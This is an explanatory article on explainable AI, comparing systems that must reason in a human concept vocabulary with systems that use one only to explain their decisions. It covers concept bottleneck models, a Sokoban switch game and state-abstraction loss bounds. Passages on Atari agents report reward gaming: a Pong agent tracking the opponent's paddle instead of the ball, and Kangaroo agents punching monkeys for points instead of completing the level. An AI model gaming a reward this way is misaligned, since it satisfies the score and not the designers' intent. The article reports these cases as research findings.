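# Explaining an AI system in an incomplete human vocabulary, and how that differs from making it reason in one

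## What is the difference between reasoning in a vocabulary and explaining in one?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to tell people why a system decided as it did. Much of the difficulty is one of language. A program that has learned to play a video game may compute its moves from pixels or from the bytes in the console's memory, while the person watching thinks of ladders, keys and skulls. Researchers call this a vocabulary mismatch. They can either give the system a list of human concepts and make it decide from that list alone, or let it learn whatever internal encoding works best and use the list only afterwards, to explain the decisions.

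People have to write the vocabulary in either case, and they leave things out. A system that must reason in an incomplete vocabulary may decide badly, while one that uses it only for explanation will decide as well as before, but some of its decisions will have no explanation in the words available. Both designs are in current use. The 2026 overview *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, lists work on learning rules of behaviour that people can read directly, and work on learning symbolic or causal models to generate explanations.

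### Sokoban with a switch

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) built a version with one box, one target and a switch. The player has four moves and four pushes, one for each direction, and a ninth action that does nothing. The switch is a cell that is green when off and pink when on, and each visit flips it. Every action costs 1 while the switch is on, but a push costs 10 while it is off.

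Suppose the switch is off, the box needs $n$ pushes, and a detour over the switch cell adds $d$ steps. Pushing straight away incurs a penalty of $10n$, while taking the detour first incurs $d + n$, so the detour is better whenever $d < 9n$. With three pushes and six extra steps, the penalties are 30 and 9, so a good player goes to the switch first.

A *representation* is the form in which a system encodes a situation when it decides. In this game it could be the picture of the board, a table of what stands on each square, or the activations of a neural network, which are the intermediate numbers it computes from its input. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, here a move or a push for every possible board. A *concept* is a property of a situation that a person can name and recognise, such as "the square above is empty" or "the switch is on". A *vocabulary* is the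 set of concepts that people have supplied for a task.

Sreedharan and colleagues built a vocabulary for the switch game by having six graduate students play it on a web page and then asking them which features of the game mattered for particular actions. The students came up with 25 distinct concepts, and the researchers kept 18, including "switch on". A computer cannot use such a phrase directly, so each concept needs a *concept classifier*, a learned model that detects whether the concept holds in a given situation. The researchers trained one small neural network per concept on pictures of boards where the concept held and where it did not. On boards held back from training, the classifiers were right 99.46% of the time on average.

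A classifier can also take the system's own activations as input, so researchers can look for human concepts in a system that was never taught any. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network that had learned ordinary Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million steps of play. Very simple classifiers could predict from the network's activations whether the player would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. The same kind of classifier did far worse when given only the board. A learned representation can therefore contain something close to a concept that people would name, but training does not guarantee that it will, or that everything useful in the representation has a human name.

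### Two arrangements, and one missing concept

In *constrained reasoning*, the system must compute its decisions from the vocabulary. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) formalizes this in two steps. A concept predictor first marks each of $k$ concepts as present (1) or absent (0) in the situation $s$, giving a row of values $g(s) = [c_1(s), \dots, c_k(s)]$. The policy $\pi$ then takes only that row as its input, so the action is $\pi(g(s))$. Concept bottleneck models, which *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes, apply the same two steps to single judgements, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma.

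The arrangement is attractive because, when the system makes a mistake, a person can look at the row of values, see that the classifier output "switch on" when the switch was off, and correct the entry.

If "switch on" is removed from the vocabulary, two boards that differ only in the colour of the switch cell produce the same row of values, so the policy has to give the same action for both. But when the player is beside the box, the right action is to push if the switch is on, and to walk away and turn it on if it is off and the detour is short. No fixed rule over the shortened vocabulary can do both. A policy that always pushes there incurs a penalty of 10 for each push while the switch is off. A policy that always heads for the switch sends the player to turn it on and walk back to the box, where every value is the same as before, so it sends the player back to the switch, this time turning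 it off. More training does not fix this, because the policy never receives the information that would separate the two boards.

In some layouts, the policy doesn't need a concept for the switch. If the shortest path to the box happens to cross the switch cell once, the player turns the switch on along the way. This is why Raman and colleagues call a concept relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse situations that call for different actions. A vocabulary can leave out many facts about the board without being worse for it.

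With an *explanation-only vocabulary*, the system decides using its own representation, such as the picture of the board, and the vocabulary is used only to explain its decisions. Deleting "switch on" from the user's list therefore doesn't change how the system plays. The colour of the switch cell is still in the picture, so a well-trained policy still takes the detour.

The trouble starts when the user asks about the system's plan, typically with an alternative in mind, which researchers call the *foil*. For example, the user might ask why the system walked over there when it could simply have pushed the box. The system can run the foil through its own model of the game and find that it costs 30, while its own plan costs 9. But it cannot explain why a push costs 10 on this board and 1 on another, because the one property that accounts for the difference is not on the list. If "switch on"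 is restored to the list, the system can explain that a push costs at least 10 while the switch is off.

The drawback of this freedom is that an explanation may cite concepts the policy never used. Under constrained reasoning, the policy computes with the concept values, so an explanation that cites them refers to something that entered the decision. A vocabulary used only for explanation doesn't guarantee this. For example, "pushing carries a higher penalty while the switch is off" can be true of the game and still explain little about a network that has only learned to cross the coloured cell before it pushes.

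### The contrast as its proponents draw it

In the 2021 position paper *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati urge other automated planning researchers to explain systems that plan in opaque ways. (PDDL is a standard language for describing planning problems by what each action requires and changes.) Their method allows the user's initial list of concepts to be incomplete, which they write makes it "a fundamentally different enterprise" from work that forces a system to make decisions using interpretable features. Forcing a system to use these features can guarantee that it considers them, but it can then do no better than the original vocabulary allows. A system that uses the vocabulary only for explanation can solve the problem in whichever representation is most efficient. It can also use its fuller internal model to detect when the list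 is too short to explain a decision, and ask the user for more concepts.

A policy over $k$ concepts cannot outperform the best policy available to a system with full information, because that system could have adopted the same policy. How far the best $k$-concept policy falls short depends on the task and the list of concepts. Passing "switch on" to the policy guarantees only that the value is available, and the policy can still learn to ignore it.

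The further claim that systems left to find their own representation will do better in practice is empirical, and Sreedharan and Kambhampati do not test it. They call the matter "widely debated" and report what they describe as the dogma of mainstream reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error, with rewards for success), which is that human-designed representations get in the way of more general and scalable methods. For this they cite, among others, Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. They also have a stake in the answer, since their own group develops explanation after the fact. Their proposal would keep some use even if the dogma were wrong, because many systems already make decisions in representations that their users cannot read, and those users still have questions.

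### Symbols for talking and symbols for thinking

In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) distinguish two motives for using symbols that debates about "symbolic" AI tend to conflate. One is communication, because people and machines need a shared language made of symbols that people already understand. The other is internal reasoning, where symbols are abstractions that a system produces for its own use. They leave open whether AI needs symbols in its internal reasoning to become generally intelligent. They want the shared language either way, so even a system that can decide well without human concepts would need them to communicate with people.

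Kambhampati and colleagues first consider two alternatives to a shared symbolic vocabulary. People could learn to read the machine's internal representations, but the researchers dismiss this as a poor way for humans to design their own future. People and machines could also exchange raw data, such as images, videos or recordings of movement. This works for skills people find hard to put into words, but the researchers expect it to put an intolerable mental load on people in longer tasks with explicit rules. They suggest that the same load may be why humans developed symbolic language. They argue that the interaction should suit humans, since it exists for their benefit. Communication also has to go both ways. In domains that people designed, people will want to give explicit advice ("never push a box into a corner") and will expect explanations of the same kind in return.

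The shared vocabulary has to come from people. A system may well form its own discrete abstractions to save computation, but Kambhampati and colleagues see little reason to expect these to match human ones.

All this is argument from a short, self-described "blue sky" paper, which includes no measurement of the mental load. Still, the switch game makes the point plausible. A video of the player crossing the coloured cell and returning to the box contains all the relevant information, but a viewer could watch it several times without working out that the colour determines the cost of a push. Sreedharan and colleagues make the same complaint about demonstrations in general, that the user sees the alternative fail or cost more but may still not recognise why.

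The distinction between talking and thinking may not last. In a footnote, Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether it will disappear once machines have developed a symbolic side for dealing with people. On one old philosophical view, human language arose for communication and then shaped thought. They leave the question open, but note that machines may not be constrained in this way because their capacities differ from ours.

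### Two ways for a list to be incomplete

Kambhampati and colleagues expect the initial vocabulary to be incomplete in most cases. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that it is also unclear whether the set of concepts in the standard data for concept bottleneck models is complete. In their textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati distinguish two reasons a concept can be missing, since each calls for a different remedy.

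Sometimes the user knows the concept but didn't think to list it. In the survey for the switch game, the researchers asked four of the six students about pushing and two about moving. Someone thinking only about how to move has little reason to mention a switch that changes the penalty for a push. The remedy is to ask again, preferably with a hint about where to look.

Other times the user does not have the concept at all. The user may be a novice, or the system may have learned something from experience that no person has yet noticed. The switch game is too simple to provide an example, so Sreedharan and Kambhampati use AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert players. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suppose that the move was based on a general pattern in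 the position that humans had not thought of and still do not understand. Asking the user for a better list of concepts would not help here, because the system would have to teach the missing one. Sreedharan and Kambhampati knew of no general method for doing this. Hewitt and colleagues do report a success in chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

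The two cases are less distinct than they seem. Hewitt and colleagues discuss the opposing view that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a missing term. Someone with no notion of a switch could still say "the player has stepped on that cell an odd number of times", which picks out the same boards if the switch is initially off. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such descriptions may exist for any concept, but object that these can be too long and clumsy to think or talk with.

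A vocabulary can lack a concept because the user forgot to list it or because nobody has it. If the user forgot it, a system that must reason in the vocabulary needs a new classifier for the concept and then a newly trained policy, since the policy now has one more input. A system that is only explained in the vocabulary needs just the new classifier, and its play doesn't change. If nobody has the concept, a system that must reason in the vocabulary can't use it in its decisions, unless some combination of listed concepts happens to pick out the same situations. An AlphaGo confined to the terms Go masters used in 2016 might never have found its 37th move. The real AlphaGo had no such restriction, and nobody has yet put the reason for the move into words.

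## How is a system made to reason over human features?

The standard design for constrained reasoning is the concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues developed it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) for judgements about single images, and other researchers have since adapted it to agents that act over many steps. Researchers hope the constraint will give them known inputs that a person can correct and a chance to notice when a system scores well for a bad reason.

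### The bottleneck

A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee X-ray looks for signs such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and then combines them into a grade. A concept bottleneck model works in the same order, with a concept predictor $g$ for the picture $x$ and a second function $f$ for the answer:

$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

Koh and colleagues build a concept bottleneck model from an ordinary image network. They resize one layer to $k$ units, one for each concept, and train each unit to match its concept.

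Each training example consists of a picture $x$, the concept values $c$ that people have marked for it, and the correct answer $y$. Training has to reduce two errors: $L_C$, the mismatch between predicted and marked concepts, and $L_Y$, the mismatch between predicted and correct answers. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. *Independent* training fits the two functions separately, with $i$ running over the pictures and $j$ over the concepts:

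$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $f$ learns from the values people marked, although in use it will receive the values that $g$ predicts, errors included. *Sequential* training fits $g$ in the same way but then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$, by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)})$, so that $f$ can adapt to the mistakes $g$ tends to make. *Joint* training fits both at once:

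$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count relative to the answer. As it approaches zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning. As it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. In between, the network can depart slightly from a concept's human meaning if that improves the answer, so the unit for "bone spur" may also carry other information. This problem is known as leakage, and because of it Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that such models have no true bottleneck.

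### Knees and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two sets of pictures. The first had 36,369 data points from a study of knee arthritis. Radiologists had graded ten concepts, and the system had to predict a severity score from 0 to 3. The second had 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The errors on held-back pictures were as follows.

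| Model | Knees: typical error in the score | Birds: species wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the constraint did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. But radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the severity score, so the vocabulary was close to complete from the start. Birders have no such official list, and the bottleneck models did worse than the ordinary network on the bird task, though joint training closed most of the gap.

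Koh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the bird attributes from the activations of the already trained ordinary network. These classifiers got about 9% of the attribute values wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Training a model on the concepts seems to help when people know in advance which ones they want.

In another experiment, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They gave each species one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. A concept such as a black wing occurs in many species, and therefore against many backgrounds, so the background was less useful for predicting it. The researchers warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not necessarily give this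 protection.

These results are six years old and relied on people marking the concepts in the training data. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that developers now also take concepts from knowledge graphs, language models or general-purpose image models. The resulting systems still often trail unconstrained networks by a wide margin once researchers control for leakage. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, attribute such gaps to the difficulty of writing a list that captures everything a task needs. De Santis and colleagues instead extract recurring patterns from a trained unconstrained network, have a language model name them, and build the bottleneck from the named patterns. Their models outperform earlier bottleneck models when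 both use the same number of concepts per decision.

### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose the model marks a bone spur on a knee X-ray, but the radiologist sees that it is only a flaw in the image. She changes that one value in $\hat c = g(x)$, and $f$ recomputes the grade without retraining. Researchers call this an intervention. It changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself, so it can make the grade more accurate even when the concept is a symptom rather than a cause.

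Koh and colleagues simulated such a radiologist by copying in the true values from the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, as expected, because its $f$ had been trained on true values. But accurate predictions don't guarantee that corrections will work. A joint model trained with a very low $\lambda$ got slightly worse when corrected, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

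The bird results are harder to interpret. Correcting several groups of attributes helped there too, but the researchers had cleaned up noisy labels by giving every bird of a species the same attribute values. Each "true" value was therefore partly a hint about the species, and Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic.

It is also generous to assume a perfect corrector. In the benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, which uses pictures of robots, a concept bottleneck model was right 83.9% of the time without help. One perfect correction per robot raised this to 95.2%. The benchmark's expert corrector raised it to 89.8%, and a language model acting as corrector barely raised it, to 84.7%.

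*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people on what happens when ordinary users work with these models, which was largely unknown before. Participants sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, or photographs of sparrows into two species. Some worked alone, some saw the model's answer, some also saw its six concepts, and some could change those concepts and watch the answer update. The model was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

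With the emails, any help from the model raised accuracy from 76% to between 81% and 83%, and being able to edit the concepts added nothing. Concepts such as "time pressure" are partly a matter of opinion, and most people already have some idea of what a fraudulent email looks like. With the sparrows, people working alone scored 73%, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, and those who could edit the concepts 83%. The last two figures do not differ reliably. About a third of the people who could edit never did so. The rest scored 86%, reliably better than those who saw only the answer. People who edited may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that motivation fully explains the result, since excluding those who never edited made no difference with the emails.

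People mostly used manual correction as intended. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and only 5% of the correct ones. So manual correction can work, but the evidence comes from a task where the concepts were plainly visible and the users were unsure of the answer.

### Choosing actions by their predicted consequences

An agent in a game needs more than a description of the current situation, because the value of a move depends on what follows. Many agents learn an action value $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual. They pick the action with the highest value. A user learns little from seeing that one action has a value of 7 and another has a value of 5. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) therefore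 built agents that compute the value from predictions people can read.

The designer first chooses some features $F$, such as fuel used or damage to a base. For each action, the agent predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if it takes that action and then follows its own policy. A second function $\hat C$ combines these totals into the action value:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat C\big(\hat Q_F(s,a)\big)$$

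In the switch game, the features could be the number of pushes made while the switch is off, each of which subtracts 10 from the value, and the number of all other actions, each of which subtracts 1. In the earlier case of three pushes and a six-step detour, if the agent heads for the switch, the predicted totals are 0 switch-off pushes and 9 other actions, a value of $-9$. If it pushes once first and then returns to its own policy, it will take the detour after all and make the last two pushes with the switch on. If the detour is still six steps long, the totals are 1 and 8, a value of $-18$.

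The explanation is the difference between the two rows of totals, with each feature multiplied by its weight. Heading for the switch saves one push with a weight of 10 and adds one action with a weight of 1. These two changes account for the whole difference of 9. The foil here is a single action followed by the agent's usual behaviour. A user who had in mind three pushes in a row would need a separate calculation.

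In this example $\hat C$ is a weighted sum, so the weights are the same everywhere. Lin and colleagues also allow $\hat C$ to be a neural network. In that case, they move in small steps from the totals of the rejected action to those of the chosen one, and average the rate at which $\hat C$ changes with each feature. These averages, each multiplied by the difference in that feature's total, again add up to the difference in value. If there are many features, the user sees only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which in the switch game is the one expensive push.

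As in other constrained systems, the explanation refers to quantities used in the decision. But the totals and the policy depend on each other, so Lin and colleagues make two updates from each batch of experience. One moves the predicted totals towards the features just observed plus the totals predicted for the next situation. The other adjusts $\hat C$ towards the observed reward plus the next action value, while holding the totals fixed. For a simplified version that stores its values in tables, they proved that the policy converges to the best one if the features are expressive enough.

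The researchers compared the agents with unconstrained ones, standard deep Q-networks, over ten training runs each. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander, the final scores were statistically indistinguishable. In Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built inside StarCraft II, the agent with 17 features won almost every game against the opponent it trained with and did at least as well as the unconstrained agents. An otherwise identical network, with a layer of the same width but no human features in it, consistently failed to learn.

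The explanations also revealed faults in the agents. In one Cart Pole position, with the cart near the left edge, the agent pushed further left. The explanation showed that it had given more weight to keeping the pole upright than to the danger of leaving the track. It acted correctly in the mirror-image position. In Tug of War, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it was saving money for an attack in the top lane while its bottom base fell. The predicted totals showed that it had detected the threat but given it too little weight, probably because its training opponent had never beaten it that way.

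### The shortcut in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use several bottlenecks in sequence. Their agents first receive a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance or speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations. The researchers then convert the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow from the situation to the action.

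On nine Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues report that their readable agents scored at least on a par with ordinary deep agents, and better in five games. The comparison somewhat favours the readable agents, because they received almost perfect information about objects from the console's memory, while the deep agents had to learn from pixels. In Boxing, however, the version whose concepts the researchers had pruned by hand scored 69, compared with 90 for the deep agent and 97 for the unpruned version.

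In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A successful agent's decision tree tested the vertical distance between the paddles and made little use of the ball. The researchers then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay. The heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation of 0.996, and since the ball flickers on the screen, the paddle may even be the more reliable guide.

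To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. The agent's score dropped to the level of random play, and so did the deep agents' scores. Nobody had suspected the deep agents, because heat maps of what mattered to their decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked right. Delfosse and colleagues then deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play with or without a visible opponent.

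The human vocabulary did not prevent the shortcut. "Height of the opponent's paddle" is a human concept, but the agent used it for a bad reason. Someone still had to look at the readable tree and notice that it was odd. That suggested which test to run, and the test exposed the same weakness in agents nobody could read.

Named concepts also make it easier to specify what an agent should do. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but agents learn to punch monkeys on the ground floor instead because that earns more points. The researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agent completed the level. Such a reward takes one line to write when "joey" and "distance" are already in the vocabulary.

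### Fewer labels and better lists

An agent may pass through millions of situations in training, and nobody can label the concepts in all of them. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the labelling by training the two halves of the policy in turn. The concept predictor is trained on a small labelled set and then frozen while the rest of the policy learns by trial and error. The improved agent reaches new situations, and the method selects for labelling those on which several concept predictors disagree most. Performance did not suffer with at most 500 labels in three simple environments and at most 5,000 in Pong and Boxing. These results assume perfect labels. Labels from the language model GPT-4o were good enough in some environments but not in others. *CDE* (2025) avoids the need for a new list of concepts in each environment by using the outlines of objects as its concepts,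 but this gives it a much poorer vocabulary.

Somebody also has to decide which concepts go on the list. Raman and colleagues automate this choice. Their method takes pairs of situations and asks how far apart their action values are, using estimates from a trained agent:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a |Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)|$$

It then selects the $k$ concepts that best separate the pairs with large differences. In Pong, the candidates were 228 yes-or-no statements about the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles. When the method could keep a quarter of the candidates and the concept values were always right, its agents did better in four of five environments, including a simulation of insulin dosing, than agents whose concepts were chosen by simpler rules.

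The choice of list also affects how much corrections help. Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained some agents and then corrected a random half of their concept values during play. After these corrections, the agents with lists chosen by the new method performed better in all four environments tested, by 87% in a grid world with a locked door but by only 0.5% in Boxing. As in the knee experiments, the corrections came from a simulated user who made no mistakes.

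*Prism* (2026) applies the bottleneck to Go and reports no measurable loss of playing strength. To test whether the concepts drive the moves, the researchers overrode the assigned concept 2,500 times, and the move changed in 69.4% of cases. They also replaced the agent's moves with random ones whenever a given concept was active. For one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, this cut the win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. That concept is named only "C16", which would mean nothing to a Go player, so a bottleneck of this kind lets people intervene on a concept without yet giving them a word for what they are changing.

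Other researchers have applied the constraint to different parts of the system. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies it to the reward, where a model uses attributes such as helpfulness and correctness to predict which of two responses people will prefer. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) apply it only to the top level of the policy. Their group, which overlaps with that of Delfosse and colleagues, had found that rules for every joystick movement become too complicated to read. In their new system, NEXUS, readable rules choose between skills, such as surfacing for air or shooting an enemy in the submarine game Seaquest, and an ordinary neural network carries out each skill.

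A language model drafts the rules, along with a separate reward for each skill. In the strictest version, exactly one rule applies at a time, so a user can trace the choice of skill to a single condition. A looser version lets several rules apply at once, for instance when the submarine is short of oxygen and under attack, and uses a learned action value to choose among them. Emunds and colleagues report that their agents perform competitively with unconstrained ones, exploit loopholes in the reward less, and cope better when the researchers simplify a game, for example by removing enemies. The comparison is fairer than the earlier one on Atari because this time the unconstrained agents received the same object lists. However, the guarantee now covers at most the choice of skill. A user can read why the submarine is surfacing, but the network that chooses its individual movements is as opaque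 as any other.

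## What does a missing feature cost such a system?

If a vocabulary lacks a concept that matters, a system that has to reason in it cannot score above a certain limit, however much it is trained. Researchers can calculate this limit in a small game. In larger tasks they have to estimate it by experiment, and they have found losses ranging from a point or two to more than half the achievable score.

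### Why there is a ceiling

A constrained policy has the form $\pi(s) = \pi_c(g(s))$, where $g(s)$ is the row of concept values and $\pi_c$ assigns an action to every possible row. An agent that sees the whole situation could follow this policy too. It could also follow many others, because it is free to act differently in two situations that share a row. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $\Pi_g$ contains only those that treat situations with the same row alike, then $\Pi_g \subseteq \Pi$, and therefore

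$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_g} V(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V(\pi)$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the total reward a policy earns on average. The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any part of it.

The argument doesn't depend on the task, the concepts or the training method. It still holds when the concept classifiers make mistakes, since a faulty classifier also computes its output from the situation. It also holds for a system that remembers earlier rows, because an agent with a full view could remember the same rows.

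The two sides are equal when at least one of the best unrestricted policies takes the same action in all situations that share a row, ignoring situations it never reaches.

The same reasoning applies to a model that predicts an answer $y$ from a picture $x$. For any measure of error $L$,

$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)), y)\big] \ge \min_h \mathbb{E}\big[L(h(x), y)\big]$$

because every $f(g(x))$ is also a function of $x$. With squared error, the gap between the two sides is exactly

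$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid g(x)]\big)^2\Big]$$

which is the average squared distance between the best prediction from the picture and the best prediction from the concepts. Suppose two equally common kinds of knee X-ray share all ten concept values but have true severities of 1 and 2. A bottleneck model can do no better than predict 1.5 for both, which adds 0.25 to the mean squared error on those X-rays.

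Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the usual assumption behind concept bottleneck models as $y \perp x \mid c$. This means that once the concept values $c$ are known, the picture carries no further information about the answer. If that is true, the bottleneck does not increase error under any measure. To preserve accuracy alone, it is enough that all pictures with the same concept values have the same most likely answer.

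### The switch game in numbers

Suppose the box needs five pushes, flipping the switch takes a detour of four moves, and the switch is equally likely to start on or off. As before, a move costs 1, and a push costs 1 with the switch on and 10 with it off.

| Policy | Cost if the switch starts on | Cost if it starts off | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the concept "switch on" | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Always pushes | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
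| Always detours once, then pushes | 54 | 9 | 31.5 |
| Pushes once, then reacts to the cost | 5 | 18 | 11.5 |

A player who lacks the concept and ignores what each push costs does best by always pushing without a detour, at almost four times the cost of a player who has the concept. Always detouring is worse, because the detour turns the switch off as often as it turns it on, so each push still costs 5.5 on average and the four extra moves add to the total. Tossing a coin before each push doesn't help, for the same reason.

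A player who can react to the first push does much better. If that push costs 1, the switch is on and the player keeps pushing. If it costs 10, the player makes the detour, which costs 4, and then finishes with four pushes at 1 each, for a total of 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. This recovers 16 of the 20.5 points lost to the missing concept. The other 4.5 points are still lost because half the time the first push costs 9 more than it needed to.

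Memory works this well because the hidden property shows up in the cost of a push, doesn't change by itself afterwards, and takes only one mistake to discover, which the player can recover from. If a wrong first push jammed the box in a corner, the player would learn about the switch too late. The cost of a push is also information from outside the vocabulary, so this player is no longer reasoning only in the listed concepts.

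The loss also depends on how much the missing property varies. If the switch starts on with probability $p$, a player who pushes regardless loses $50 - 45p$ points on average, while a player with the concept loses $9 - 4p$. At $p = 0.9$ these are 9.5 and 5.4, so the extra loss from the missing word is 4.1 points, compared with 20.5 at $p = 0.5$. If the switch always starts on, there is no extra loss. Someone who tests a vocabulary only on boards where the switch starts on will therefore conclude that the vocabulary is complete.

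### Which situations can safely share a row

Reinforcement-learning researchers already had a theory of this problem, called *state abstraction*, which means treating several situations as one so that a task becomes small enough to solve. Raman and colleagues point out that a concept vocabulary is a special case, since it merges all the situations that its words don't distinguish.

Merging situations is harmless if each action has the same value in all of them under the best policy. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) illustrates this with Upworld, a grid in which the agent can move left, right or up and earns a reward only at the top. Every square in a row is equally far from the reward, so the agent can ignore its column. A grid ten squares high and four wide shrinks from 40 situations to 10 without losing any reward, and a wider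 grid of the same height would also shrink to 10.

In practice, merged situations are rarely identical, so Abel and colleagues asked how much is lost when they are only similar. Suppose that for any two merged situations and any action, the best action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that a reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. Then from every starting situation the loss is at most

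$$V^*(s) - V^{\phi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. $V^{\phi}$ is the value of a policy the researchers get by averaging the rewards and transitions within each merged group and solving the resulting smaller task.

In the proof, averaging within a group shifts an action value by at most $\varepsilon$. Similar shifts at later steps, each discounted, bring the total error to at most $\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The shifted values can be too high by that much for a bad action and too low by the same amount for the best one, so a policy that relies on them can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in one choice. This loss can recur at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

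The guarantee is weak unless the merged situations are nearly the same. No policy's total reward can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. Abel and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ in their experiments, which means totals can reach 20 but action values have to agree to within 0.025. Raman and colleagues apply the bound to concepts by setting $\varepsilon$ to the largest difference between any two situations that share a row, so a single badly merged pair can make the bound uninformative, however rarely it occurs. The switch game has such a pair of boards. With five pushes to go, pushing at once leads to a total cost of 5 on one and 18 on the other. The game also has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), which makes the bound infinite.

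A small example from Raman and colleagues shows how far the bound can be from the actual loss. Four positions, numbered 1 to 4, form a ring, and at each step the agent can stay or move either way. It earns 1 for each step it begins at position 1 or 3 and nothing for each step it begins at 2 or 4. The agent needs only the concept "the number is even", because it should stay on odd numbers and move off even ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy earns an average of 9.5 over the four starting positions, as much as an agent with a full view can earn.

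If the only concept is "the number is divisible by 3", positions 1, 2 and 4 share a row. The agent's best choice for that row is to move, even though staying is better at position 1, so its average falls to 9.1. The value of staying differs by 1.9 between positions 1 and 2, so the bound allows a loss of 380 in a task where no agent can earn more than 10. The real loss is at most 0.9 from any starting position. The bound can be used to certify an excellent vocabulary, but not to estimate the loss from a poor one.

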